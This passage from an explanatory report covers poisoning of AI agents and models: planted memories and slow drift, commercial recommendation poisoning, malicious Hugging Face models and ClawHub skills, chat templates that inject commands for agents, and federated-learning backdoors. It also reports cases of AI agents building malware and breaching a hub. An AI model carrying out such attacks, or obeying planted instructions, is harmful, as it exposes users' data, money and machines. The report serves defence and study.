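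The researchers built assistants from five published memory systems and ran each on four language models. Every assistant first processed five days of simulated office mail, so its memory wasn't empty. Across 16 scenarios, each repeated five times, the assistants saved the false content about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. The least vulnerable system, ExpeL, still acted on it in 28% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. ExpeL stores past attempts at tasks as examples, and the researchers think the model treats these as less authoritative than stored facts.

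Many memory systems rewrite text before storing it, which can destroy a planted message. Only ExpeL and Mem0, the two systems that rewrote text the most, saved less than 100% of the false content. *MemPoison* (2026) criticises earlier studies for assuming that systems store text directly. It describes an attack that uses a trigger resembling a name, since models tend to keep names unchanged when they rewrite text.

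### Effects that appear later

A planted memory may do nothing for a long time. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes one that arrives in a single email and activates only when the user discusses a sensitive topic. A security test that ends with the session in which the memory was planted would miss it.

Two University of Calgary researchers studied 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. One of them describes the work in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*. The four types of attack were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. The last two became apparent only in later interactions and could escape checks of individual steps.

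Slow drift is hard to catch. Suppose planted notes lead a purchasing agent to raise its own spending limit by 2% per session. No single increase would worry a reviewer, but after 35 sessions the limit would have doubled (1.02^35 ≈ 2). To notice, the reviewer would have to compare the current limit with the original one.

### Companies that already do it

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some businesses are trying to plant memories in their customers' assistants, a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Their websites or emails offer a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the customer's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt combines a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

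Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different requests of this kind in emailed links. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. Free software generates the buttons, and its makers advertise it as a way to get cited more often by AI systems.

These figures count attempts and don't show how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction. Microsoft found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several behaviours that others had reported. The search also covered only links in emails, so it would have missed text hidden in web pages, as in the travel example.

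All 31 were real businesses, not scammers or hackers. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, told IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers don't yet use the method broadly and that most demonstrations come from researchers. The absence of criminals among the 31 fits his view, which is plausible for crime but leaves out this commercial use.

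The lack of known criminal cases is only weak evidence that there are none. A poisoned memory involves no malware or stolen password for an investigator to find, and by the time it causes harm, the user may have forgotten the page or email it came from. Criminals have already taken the first step, publishing text for agents to read. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports ten sets of hidden instructions on the live web, whose aims included financial fraud and the theft of access keys.

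The buttons place the planted request in the user's own message, so a system that labels memories by where they entered would probably attribute the resulting memory to the user, its most trusted source.

### Screening memories before the agent saves them

Faizan proposes that an agent store each memory with its source, date, whether the user has confirmed it, and a risk score. The score rises by 30 points for wording meant to steer future behaviour, 30 for an unfamiliar contact or domain, 40 for a contradiction with an existing memory, and 20 for a sensitive subject such as payments or security contacts. The agent rejects or isolates memories with high scores, or asks the user about them.

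His program contains a simpler version, which adds 25 points for each kind of suspicious word and 25 if the user has not confirmed the memory. It blocks any memory that scores 50 or more. This catches the fake travel firm, but a true, unconfirmed note about the company's "official booking" portal would score 75 and also be blocked. A false note that avoided the listed words would score 25 and pass.

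Language models make better judges than word lists, but mainly when the planted text is worded as a command. Torres and colleagues asked ChatGPT to find injected instructions in their attack emails. It detected 85% of those that gave orders, but only 6% of those that politely stated a false fact. Dong and colleagues found that detection also depended on the judge's instructions. A judge told to look for redirected patient data flagged 131 of 135 attack questions on one hospital database, but none of those sent to the shopping agent. A judge told to look for any risk flagged 123 of the 135, but also 34 of 50 harmless questions.

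Sunil and colleagues tested a filter that gave each memory a trust score between 0 and 1. It could even compare the agent's answers with the correct ones, which an ordinary operator would not have. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the filter rejected all 23 memories it examined, which kept out false memories but left the agent with none. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 memories and scored each of them 1.0, although 54 of the 82 were poisoned.

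The hardest case for any filter is an ordinary sentence that is false. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this on Aegis, his own company's memory system. He used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the agent must find facts in long chat histories. For each question, he added three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer, for example that the user has 15 playlists when the true number is 20. These false memories made up 1.2% of the total.

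Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The system's filter, which had detected 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test, rejected none of the 360 false memories. Karunanidhi argues that no filter of this kind could do much better, because nothing in the sentence about playlists shows that the number is wrong.

Torres and colleagues report the best result for screening. Their strictest defence has one language model score each new memory on seven points, including its source, whether it contradicts other memories and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. A second model checks the first, and another check follows when the agent retrieves a memory. This cut the attack's average success rate to below 12% on three of the four language models and to 20% on the fourth. In the memory system the researchers report in detail, answer quality fell by at most about 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale for most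 models.

The two results are compatible because the attacks differ. A new email address for a colleague could redirect messages, and a judge can detect that danger without verifying the address. A wrong number of playlists isn't dangerous, so the same judge would be unlikely to flag it. Torres and colleagues also tested the defence only against attackers who didn't know about it, and expect that some who did could get around it.

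### Ranking memories by source

If false memories get past the filter, the system can still prefer memories from trusted sources when it retrieves them. Aegis does this by adding a bonus for trust to the similarity between a memory and the question. Leaving out its minor terms, the formula is:

score = (similarity weight × similarity) + (trust weight × trust)

Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for web pages and other outside material. A false outside memory therefore ranks above a true one from the user if its lead in similarity is greater than

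0.7 × trust weight ÷ similarity weight

Aegis shipped with a trust weight of 0.15 and a similarity weight of 0.60, so a lead of more than 0.175 was enough. Karunanidhi's false memories reused the wording of the questions and had a lead of 0.32. With weights of 0.35 and 0.45, the lead would have to exceed 0.544. He measured the accuracy of the agent's answers in three situations:

| Contents of the memory | No ranking by source | Shipped weights | Higher trust weight |
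|---|---|---|---|
| False memories from outside, everything else trusted | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| The same, but with many harmless memories from outside | 31.7% | Not tested | 70.0% |
| No false memories, but the true answers came from outside | 85.8% | Not tested | 4.2% |

The shipped setting made no measurable difference. The higher weight helped as long as the agent didn't need outside information. The 70% in the second row is a best case, because none of the harmless outside memories contained an answer, and removing them also removed distractions.

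The third row shows the drawback. Even without an attack, the agent could no longer retrieve any memory that contained an answer. It usually responded that it had no answer, which is better than a false answer but makes the memory useless. Real systems will rarely depend on outside sources for everything. Karunanidhi estimates that an agent that gets 10% of its evidence from such sources would fail to answer about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer.

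Even with the higher weight, 8.8% of the retrieved text in the first situation was false, presumably because the false memories resembled the questions so closely. In the other two situations, genuine outside memories, which nobody had written to match a question, disappeared completely.

Karunanidhi suggests replacing the bonus with a quota on how many outside memories the agent retrieves at once. He has not built one, and its effect would depend heavily on its size. His agent retrieved 15 memories per question, and without a defence three of them were false. A quota of three would have changed nothing. Lowering it to one would have left a single false memory, but it would also exclude most of the evidence when an answer depends on several web pages.

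All of this assumes the labels are right. Karunanidhi cites work by Louck (2026) on how an attacker can disguise where text came from. For example, if an agent reads an untrusted page and saves a summary, the system may label the summary as the agent's work. To prevent this, the software has to attach the original source when the text arrives and keep it attached to every later summary.

### Contradictions, confirmation and expiry

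Checking whether a new memory contradicts old ones can catch some falsehoods that look harmless alone. In the travel example, the check would reveal that the company already has an official booking portal. It can't help if the memory contains nothing on the subject, and it doesn't show which of two conflicting claims is right. True updates also contradict old memories. In LongMemEval, 78 of the 500 questions concern facts that changed during the chat history, and an agent that rejected every contradiction would get many of these wrong. Faizan therefore proposes holding the new memory until the user confirms it.

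Users would soon stop reading confirmation requests if they had to approve every memory, so confirmation suits the few subjects where an error could do serious harm, such as payment details and security contacts. It works only if the request names the source, because a user who learns that "ABC Travel Support" comes from a web page they never opened has a reason to refuse. None of these experiments measured how often real users would spot a false memory. Kasabji recommends that a person also approve any payment, contract or major system change, which would limit the damage from false memories that were missed earlier.

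Deleting memories after a set time is simple but imprecise. A two-week limit would have stopped the travel attack, which took a month to work, but would also have erased the user's seat preference. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant a record shortly before the victim's question, so it has no time to expire. Lowering a memory's score as it ages also failed in a simulation. The 54 poisoned memories that Sunil and colleagues' filter had accepted started with perfect scores, and none fell below the cut-off. Kasabji suggests letting only unconfirmed memories from outside sources expire, which would keep the user's own preferences.

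A newer method, *DriftGuard* (2026), estimates how much each retrieved memory changes the agent's action, instead of judging the memory by how it looks. In one example, a suspicious-looking memory has no influence, while a normal-looking one makes the agent send a payment to the wrong place. The estimate can show an operator when a payment depends on one unconfirmed note from a web page, but it can't show whether a memory is false, because a correct payment address would influence the action just as much.

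## Tampered models and add-ons on public hubs

Many developers download a finished model instead of training one. Jiang (2025), writing for the security company Socket, counts over 2 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public hub. An attacker who publishes there can reach users directly, without planting text online and waiting for a crawler to collect it.

A download usually contains the model's weights, settings and loading scripts. Harmful code in any of these files can attack the user's computer even if the model works perfectly. Altered weights change the model's behaviour without attacking the computer, as in the dormant models that turn harmful after fine-tuning. A model can also learn a backdoor from poisoned data without anyone tampering with its files, and the developer may not know that anything is wrong.

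### A fake OpenAI release in first place

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in an imitation on Hugging Face called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

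The script first displayed fake training output, so it looked like an ordinary loader. It then called a function whose name suggested that it checked the files' integrity. This function fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, the command started a chain of downloads that ended with a program for stealing passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and selected files. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without an error message. Because the command was stored on another site, the attacker could replace the malware without changing the repository.

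The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two machine-generated patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The CyberSec Guru's *Malicious “OpenAI Privacy Filter” Hits #1 on Hugging Face* points out that the list is based on downloads and likes, so bots can push a repository up it until real users notice the repository.

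Nobody has published a count of actual victims. The 244,000 downloads are a poor estimate, because a bot that only raises the counter infects no one, and a real user could be infected only by running the script on Windows.

HiddenLayer published its first warning while the repository was still online. By the next morning, Hugging Face's security team had confirmed that the repository broke the site's terms of service and had removed it. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had already run the script to wipe the computer and replace every password stored on it.

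The attack had probably started earlier. HiddenLayer found six more repositories under another account, all uploaded on 24 April. They used a nearly identical loader that fetched its command from the same address. Their names resembled those of popular models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

### Malicious skills for agents

A skill is an add-on that gives an agent written instructions, and sometimes scripts, for a task such as summarising videos. ClawHub is a public marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers.

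Oren Yomtov of Koi Security, helped by his own OpenClaw agent, audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub around the start of February 2026. According to SC Media, he found 341 malicious ones, or 12%, of which 335 seemed to belong to one campaign. These skills told users to install a missing component first, which was a data stealer on macOS and a program that records keystrokes on Windows. The Windows program came in a password-protected archive, which a scanner cannot read without the password.

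Other researchers also counted malicious skills. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, cites Bitdefender's figure. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* gives the highest count, and its *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools* reports Acronis's count.

| Count | Malicious skills | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 341 | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the time |
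| Bitdefender | About 17% | The skills it analysed from the first few weeks |
| Researchers cited by VPN Central | 1,184 | Packages from 12 accounts, up to 5 February |
| Acronis | 575 | Skills from 13 accounts |

These counts probably overlap, so adding them would be misleading. Koi's is the easiest to interpret because it covers the whole marketplace at a single point in time. The 1,184 packages apparently include some that had already been taken down.

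A few accounts published most of the 1,184 packages, and one published 677 of them. ClawHub let any GitHub account more than a week old publish, so stricter rules for new accounts might have stopped more skills than inspecting each one. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) reports that ClawHub has since arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check skills. It also cites a separate audit by Snyk, in which 283 of 3,984 skills exposed passwords or access keys to the language model. That is a design flaw and does not show that the developers meant harm.

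Unit 42 explains that a skill has the same authority as the agent. A malicious skill can therefore use the agent's files, stored passwords and logged-in accounts without exploiting a software flaw. Defences against prompt injection help little here, because they try to stop an agent from obeying text it has merely read, whereas an agent is supposed to follow the skills its user installs.

### Working models with a hidden program

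In November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports 2,428 downloads. All five used GGUF, a common file format for running language models on a personal computer.

Two of the models came from one account, which had attached a Windows program to the end of each file, after the weights. Software that runs GGUF models ignores this part of the file, so the models worked normally. On 26 November, the account changed the models' chat template, the text that defines how the software formats a conversation for the model. From then on, every answer began with a command. Running the command in a terminal would extract and start the hidden program, but chatting with the model was harmless by itself.

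The other three models came from a second account and contained no hidden program. 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* that the models' chat templates reacted to certain words in the user's message by inserting a false system instruction. The instruction told any agent able to run commands to download and run a script. This had the same effect as a backdoor with a trigger, although the attacker had not poisoned any training data. Replacing the template would remove the false instruction, and is much easier than removing a backdoor from the weights.

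The count of five repositories out of 3.27 million covers only certain attacks. The scanning tool Malspark released looks for attached data and suspicious instructions at the beginning and end of a file. It cannot detect changes to the weights in between or a backdoor the model learned in training. Removal from one hub also gave incomplete protection. Faisal reports that a copy of one model was still available on Ollama, another source of downloadable models.

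### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a specification for signing models. It uses the hashes and digital signatures introduced at the start, but applies them to a whole folder of files:

1. The publisher's software computes a cryptographic hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
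3. The publisher signs the manifest, so that a single signature protects all the files.
4. If the publisher signs through Sigstore, a public signing service, Sigstore records the signature in a log that anyone can search.
5. Before loading the model, the user's software computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest. It also checks that the signature is valid and comes from the publisher the user expects.

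Suppose a company signs a manifest listing the hash of each file in its gardening model, and an attacker then changes one line of the model's chat template. The changed file's hash no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker also edits the manifest, the company's signature is no longer valid. The attacker could sign the new manifest with another key, but the user's software would then detect that the signer is not the company.

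OpenSSF specifies that the signature goes in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. Publishers can sign with their own keys, certificates from their organisation, or Sigstore. With Sigstore, they prove their identity by logging in to an account and don't have to protect a secret key for years. The public log discourages misuse of that account, because a company can search the log for signatures in its name that it did not make. A publisher who signs with a private key can skip the log, but then nobody can make this check.

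The last step works only if the user knows whom to expect. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to check for a particular IBM e-mail address. Users should get that address from IBM's own website, because an attacker can put a false one on the page they are trying to check.

Companies had begun to adopt model signing by 2026, but it is not yet generally required. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced the first full version of the model-signing software, developed with OpenSSF, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. HiddenLayer lists NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle among the hubs adopting the standard. IBM describes its signatures partly as a way to collect feedback, which suggests it is still trying them out.

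### A bill of materials for a model

A signature covers a model's finished files but not what went into them. A bill of materials for AI lists the model's training datasets, parent models and software components. The developer records the name, the version and ideally the hash of each, then signs the list.

Like other provenance records, a bill of materials helps mainly after someone discovers a problem. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a hub could search its bills of materials for models trained on it, then for models built on those.

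The search misses any dataset that a developer left out, and an entry that lists only "web crawl" does not show whether the data included a particular poisoned page.

Formats for such lists already exist, including SPDX and CycloneDX, which Sigstore's Cosign tool supports. But it was unclear how a bill of materials should relate to a model's signature. In an issue on the model-signing project's GitHub page, ralphbean asked whether the signature should include the hashes of other signed records, such as a bill of materials. Users could then tell which list belongs to which model and would notice if someone replaced the list. But the developer would have to sign the model again after every correction to the list.

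### What a valid signature leaves open

Signing protects well against an intruder who breaks into a hub. In July 2026, an autonomous agent system broke into Hugging Face and stole internal credentials. The company saw no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). If the intruder had replaced a signed model's weights, any user who verified the signature would have noticed.

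Signing does not help if the problem was there before the publisher signed:

| Corruption | Introduced after signing | Present before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful code | Verification fails | Verification succeeds |
| Altered weights | Verification fails | Verification succeeds |
| Backdoor learned from poisoned data | Not possible, because further training would alter the weights | Verification succeeds |

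The people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it themselves, and their valid signature would have proved only that the files came from them. A user could have spotted the fraud by insisting on OpenAI's signature, if OpenAI had signed the original. The five models from November pose the same problem, since an account's owners can sign each new version they upload.

Even an honest and careful publisher can release a model with a learned backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents performed normally on standard tests, so a developer could unknowingly sign such a model. Verifying the signature would then confirm that the user had received an exact copy of the backdoored model. Finding the backdoor would require the weight-auditing methods described earlier, none of which is fully reliable.

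### Safe formats and malware scanning

Older model files often use pickle, a Python format that can run code as soon as someone opens the file. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two such models that gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged them, and they apparently stayed online for more than eight months. The models' creator had deliberately damaged the files. The harmful code ran before the program reached the damaged part, but the scanner reported an error there and missed the code. Hugging Face has since improved the scanner.

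Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the weights and a description of their layout, so opening the file cannot run code. It does not protect against other files in the same download. The fake Privacy Filter used an ordinary script, and a poisoned chat template can accompany weights in any format.

A settings file can also point to code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports a case that the security company JFrog found in November. An AI agent uploaded a fake Llama model whose settings file named the attacker's program as the loader. If the user had allowed code from the repository, the program ran before any weights were read. The agent infected its own machine 14 seconds after the upload and published its own passwords. JFrog found no other victims, and Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. Users can block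 this attack by refusing to run code from a repository, although some genuine models then won't load.

Malware scanning covers more kinds of files. *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, by Carreira and Quintero, describes continuous checks of over 2.2 million public repositories. Scanners are good at recognising known malware, but attackers can keep changing it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware* reports that criminals targeting Android phones used Hugging Face to host a new version of their program about every 15 minutes. Each version had a different hash but behaved the same way, so Bitdefender recommends looking at behaviour. The AI agent's account hosted a second model, which had no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it.

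No malware scanner can find altered weights or a learned backdoor, because both consist of ordinary numbers.

### Reputation, pinned versions and isolation

Popularity is a weak sign of safety, since the fake Privacy Filter had 667 likes. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports another campaign that used both platforms to lead people to malware. A link from the developer's official website is better evidence, since an attacker would have to break into that site to fake it. A publisher's long record also helps, but less so if someone steals the account.

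Pinning means always downloading one exact version of a model rather than the newest. In the November case, a user who had pinned the first version would have kept the original chat template. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* states that the hidden program was already in that version, but nothing in that version prompted the user to run it. Pinning also delays security fixes, and if the pinned version was harmful from the start, it keeps the user on that version.

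Isolation limits the damage from all three kinds of corruption, even if nobody detects them. The user runs the model in a separate environment without access to passwords, private files or, where possible, the internet. An agent needs some access to be useful, but its operator can limit that access to what the task requires and have a person approve each command. An isolated model can still give false or biased answers.

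Running software in isolation first is also a poor test of whether it is safe. The program behind the fake Privacy Filter checked for signs of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers often use to study malware. A user who sees nothing suspicious in a virtual machine and then moves the software to an ordinary computer could still have their passwords stolen.

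## Finding poison among private contributions

Hospitals that want to train a model together often cannot share their patients' records. Federated learning lets each hospital train on its own records and share only the resulting changes to the model. This protects patients, but it rules out many of the defences described so far, because nobody can inspect all the training data.

In each round of training, a central server sends the current model to a group of participants, such as hospitals or phones. Each participant trains the model on its own data and returns an update, a list of the changes to every parameter. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and starts the next round.

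Updates can still reveal private data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues at Google, 2016) describes a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. Some of its parameters change only if the user has typed a particular word, so anyone who sees the update can tell which words the user typed. The paper presents a protocol for secure aggregation, which lets a server learn the sum of many participants' contributions without learning any individual contribution.

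### How random masks hide each update

Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, called a mask. One adds it to their update and the other subtracts it.

Suppose three clinics each contribute one number. Clinics A and B enter 2 and 3, but clinic C enters 100 to poison the data. The software keeps only the last three digits of every result, so 1,144 becomes 144, and a negative result such as −114 wraps around to 886.

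| Clinic | True number | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | + 412 + 730 | 144 |
| B | 3 | − 412 + 295 | 886 |
| C | 100 | − 730 − 295 | 75 |
| Sum | 105 | 0 | 1,105, which becomes 105 |

Every mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the masks cancel in the sum. The server gets the total, 105, but can't determine who distorted it, or whether anyone did. The poisoner's message even happens to be the smallest of the three. In a real update, participants mask thousands or millions of numbers this way.

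If a phone loses its connection after the others have applied their masks, some masks no longer cancel. The phones therefore give one another encrypted pieces of their secrets in advance, so that a large enough group can reconstruct the missing masks. But a server could falsely report that a phone had dropped out and use the pieces to uncover its update. To prevent this, each phone adds another mask of its own. The others will help the server remove either a phone's paired masks or its own mask, but never both.

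When 1,024 users each send about a million numbers, the protocol transmits 1.73 times as much data as sending the updates unprotected. According to *DisAgg* (2026), the main difficulty with larger groups is that the server must ask all remaining participants for pieces of the missing secrets whenever someone drops out. A refinement from 2020 reduces this work by having each participant exchange masks with only a few others.

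The security analysis by Bonawitz and colleagues assumes that all users follow the protocol honestly. It covers a server that tries to spy on users, but not a user who tries to corrupt the model.

### A backdoor from a single participant

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed how much a dishonest user can do. If an attacker only trains on bad examples, averaging with the honest updates dilutes the effect. Their attacker instead trained a backdoored model and magnified its difference from the current one:

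update sent = 100 × (backdoored model − current model)

In the experiments, the server added one hundredth of each update to the model, so an attacker who wanted to raise a parameter by 0.2 sent an update of 20. Late in training, honest participants' updates largely cancel out, so the new shared model is almost identical to the attacker's.

The researchers tested an image classifier with 100 participants and a next-word predictor trained on the posts of about 80,000 Reddit users. One backdoor made the classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds. Others made the predictor finish a certain sentence with a chosen word, such as a brand name. One attacker in a single training round could raise a backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without lowering the model's normal accuracy. The rate then fell gradually, but even a weak backdoor worked for more than 20 further rounds. Ordinary data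 poisoning failed to plant a backdoor in one round.

When attackers could take part repeatedly, 8 of the 80,000 users were enough to achieve an average success rate of 50% on the word predictor. Data poisoning needed far more users to match this. The paper gives the number as 400 in the introduction but as 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000, in the results.

These were small models, with 2.7 million and 10 million parameters. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also describes this kind of attack as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems.

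Secure aggregation hid the attack, but removing it would not have solved the problem. Honest updates differ widely because participants have different data, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker could train the backdoored model to look normal. The researchers also tried replacing the average with a median, which gives outliers little influence. This lowered the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack, since it also discounts honest users with unusual data. Selecting the single model closest to its neighbours made the attack easier, because an attacker could submit a backdoored model very close to the current one.

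### Proving that an update is small

The attack depends on a very large update, so a limit on size should stop it. The server must then check the size of something it cannot see. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, do this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true and reveal nothing else about the data. Their system works as follows:

1. The participant sends a commitment to each number in the update. A commitment is like a sealed envelope: it hides the number, but the participant cannot change the number afterwards.
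2. The participant attaches a proof that the hidden numbers are within the limit.
3. The server checks the proof and discards the update if the check fails.
4. The server adds up the valid commitments and opens only the total.

With a limit of 5, clinic C can enter at most 5 instead of 100, so the sum cannot exceed 10 (2 + 3 + 5). The server still doesn't know which clinic sent what.

The system can limit each number separately or the length of the whole update, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. If it limits the length, participants also have to prove that each number is small, because the arithmetic wraps around. In the three-digit example, an attacker could enter 500. Its square is 250,000, which ends in 000, so the software would add zero to the sum.

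A dishonest participant can also spoil the sum by using masks that don't cancel. Lycklama and colleagues' server detects this, abandons the round and tries again with other participants. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) has two versions. ACORN-detect detects cheating but has to abort, so one persistent cheater could keep stopping the training. ACORN-robust identifies the cheaters and removes their contributions, but needs more communication steps as the group grows. *Armadillo* does the same in a fixed number of steps.

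### What the proofs cost

In *EIFFeL* (2021), the participants share the work of checking one another's hidden updates. The method can enforce any rule, not only a size limit. In a test with 100 participants and 10% poisoning, it trained a model to recognise handwritten digits as accurately as one trained without poisoning, at 2.4 seconds per step. Its drawback is that the amount of data exchanged grows with the square of the number of participants.

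Bell and colleagues compared how much data each participant must transfer. They assumed that at most 5% of participants cheat and at most 5% drop out.

| Method | 100 participants, 10,000 numbers each | 1,000 participants, about 262,000 numbers each | Completes the round despite cheaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected updates | 31 KB | 705 KB | Yes, but the server sees every update |
| Secure aggregation alone | 45 KB | 1,030 KB | No |
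| RoFL | Over 2 MB (estimate) | Over 51 MB | Not if masks fail to cancel |
| EIFFeL | 94 MB | 240 GB (estimate) | Yes |
| ACORN-detect | 47 KB | 1,032 KB | No |
| ACORN-robust | 365 KB | 1,350 KB | Yes |

ACORN needs so little data because a participant can commit to the whole update at once, while RoFL needs a commitment for every number in it. ACORN-robust needs more data if many participants misbehave. When up to a third may cheat and a third may drop out, the figure in the third column rises from 1,350 KB to 14 MB.

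The data problem is largely solved, so the main remaining burden is computing time. For an image classifier with 273,000 parameters, a training round took each participant 21 seconds with secure aggregation alone and 97 to 100 seconds with ACORN-detect. Across four tasks, the proofs multiplied the participant's time by 1.8 to 21, with the largest increase where training was very quick. These times come from a laptop, and a phone took about three times as long to produce the proofs. Bell and colleagues did not time ACORN-robust.

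Lycklama and colleagues save time by checking only a random sample of the numbers in a participant's update. The server chooses the sample after the participant has committed to the update, so the participant can't put the bad numbers where they won't be checked. If 0.5% of the numbers break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 would miss all of them roughly once in 100 million attempts (0.995^3,700 ≈ 10^−8). For 262,000 parameters, sampling cut the time to produce a proof from 154 seconds to 9.

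The calculation assumes that an attacker has to change many parameters. Lycklama and colleagues believe an attack that changed only a few would have to be extremely sophisticated. But Bell and colleagues, discussing such checks in general, argue that a large change to one or a few parameters can corrupt a model. If they are right, a check is safe only if it covers every parameter.

### Why small updates can still plant a backdoor

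A size limit applies to each round separately. With a limit of 5, clinic C can still add 100 over 20 rounds, as much as it added in one round without the limit. The distortion builds up unless the honest participants' updates push the model back.

Lycklama and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with 3,383 participants, 30 of whom took part in each round, including one attacker who took part in every round. When the attacker tried to make the model read ordinary 7s as 1s, honest participants had plenty of 7s to correct the model with, and the attack's success rate stayed below 10% throughout training. When the attacker targeted only 7s written in the European style, which few participants had, the success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds. A similar attack on photographs, which made the model mistake one airline's planes for trucks, took 500 rounds to reach 50%.

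An attacker can create a rare case instead of finding one that occurs naturally. When the researchers added a pattern of pixels to ordinary images, the attack succeeded on those too, because no honest participant had images with that pattern. This is probably also why clean data failed to remove rare triggers in the experiments on training documents.

The attacker doesn't have to manipulate the update itself, either. Training honestly on mislabelled images also planted rare-case backdoors, though sometimes less effectively. The proof that the resulting update is small is genuine, but it doesn't show that the labels were right.

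A tighter limit would slow this attack but also make it harder for the model to learn from unusual honest data. If one hospital treats all the patients with a rare disease, its updates may look like an attack. Lycklama and colleagues recommend setting the limit at 1.5 times the median size that participants report. The median stays reliable as long as fewer than half of the participants lie, and the limit shrinks as honest updates become smaller late in training. This limit stopped the attacks on common cases without slowing training.

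The limit still makes an attack much harder in a large network. A server that picks participants at random from millions of phones will rarely choose the same attacker many times. Lycklama and colleagues estimate that the attacker would need to control more than 1% of participants, or hundreds of thousands of devices in the largest networks. Ten hospitals training together lack this protection if all of them take part in every round, so one dishonest member could apply the slow attack from the start. But the hospitals know one another and could agree to outside audits of their data.

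### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

Differential privacy guarantees that one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a set factor, usually written as e^ε. The training software does this by adding random noise to obscure each record's effect. A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee and usually more noise.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, showed that the same guarantee limits poisoning, since a poisoned record is also a single record. An attacker who changes k records makes k such steps, and the factors multiply:

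probability of an output with k poisoned records ≤ e^(kε) × its probability without them

Suppose ε is 0.1 and a model trained on clean data has a one-in-a-million chance of turning out harmful in a particular way.

| Poisoned records | Largest possible factor | Largest possible chance of the harmful result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 in a million |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million |
| 50 | 148 | 148 in a million |
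| 250 | 7 × 10^10 | No limit, because the formula gives more than 100% |

The guarantee is therefore strong against ten records and worthless against 250, the number of documents that planted a backdoor in the pretraining experiments.

An attack may still fail when the differential privacy guarantee is too weak to rule it out. Ma and colleagues tested how much protection remained in practice by attacking simple statistical models. With 317 data points and an ε of 0.1, changing 10 points had little effect, but the effect grew as they changed 20 to 100. In another test, with an ε of 1, they changed 100 of 1,598 wine records and moved the predicted quality of a poor wine towards a high score. The attacks generally did less damage than the guarantee allows. Either differential privacy protects better than the theory guarantees, or stronger attacks exist.

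Many systems use a weaker form of differential privacy, which allows a small probability, called δ, on top of the factor. Ma and colleagues found that this also weakens the protection against poisoning. An attacker who can change only a limited number of records can never reach the target perfectly under the strict form, but may be able to under the weaker form.

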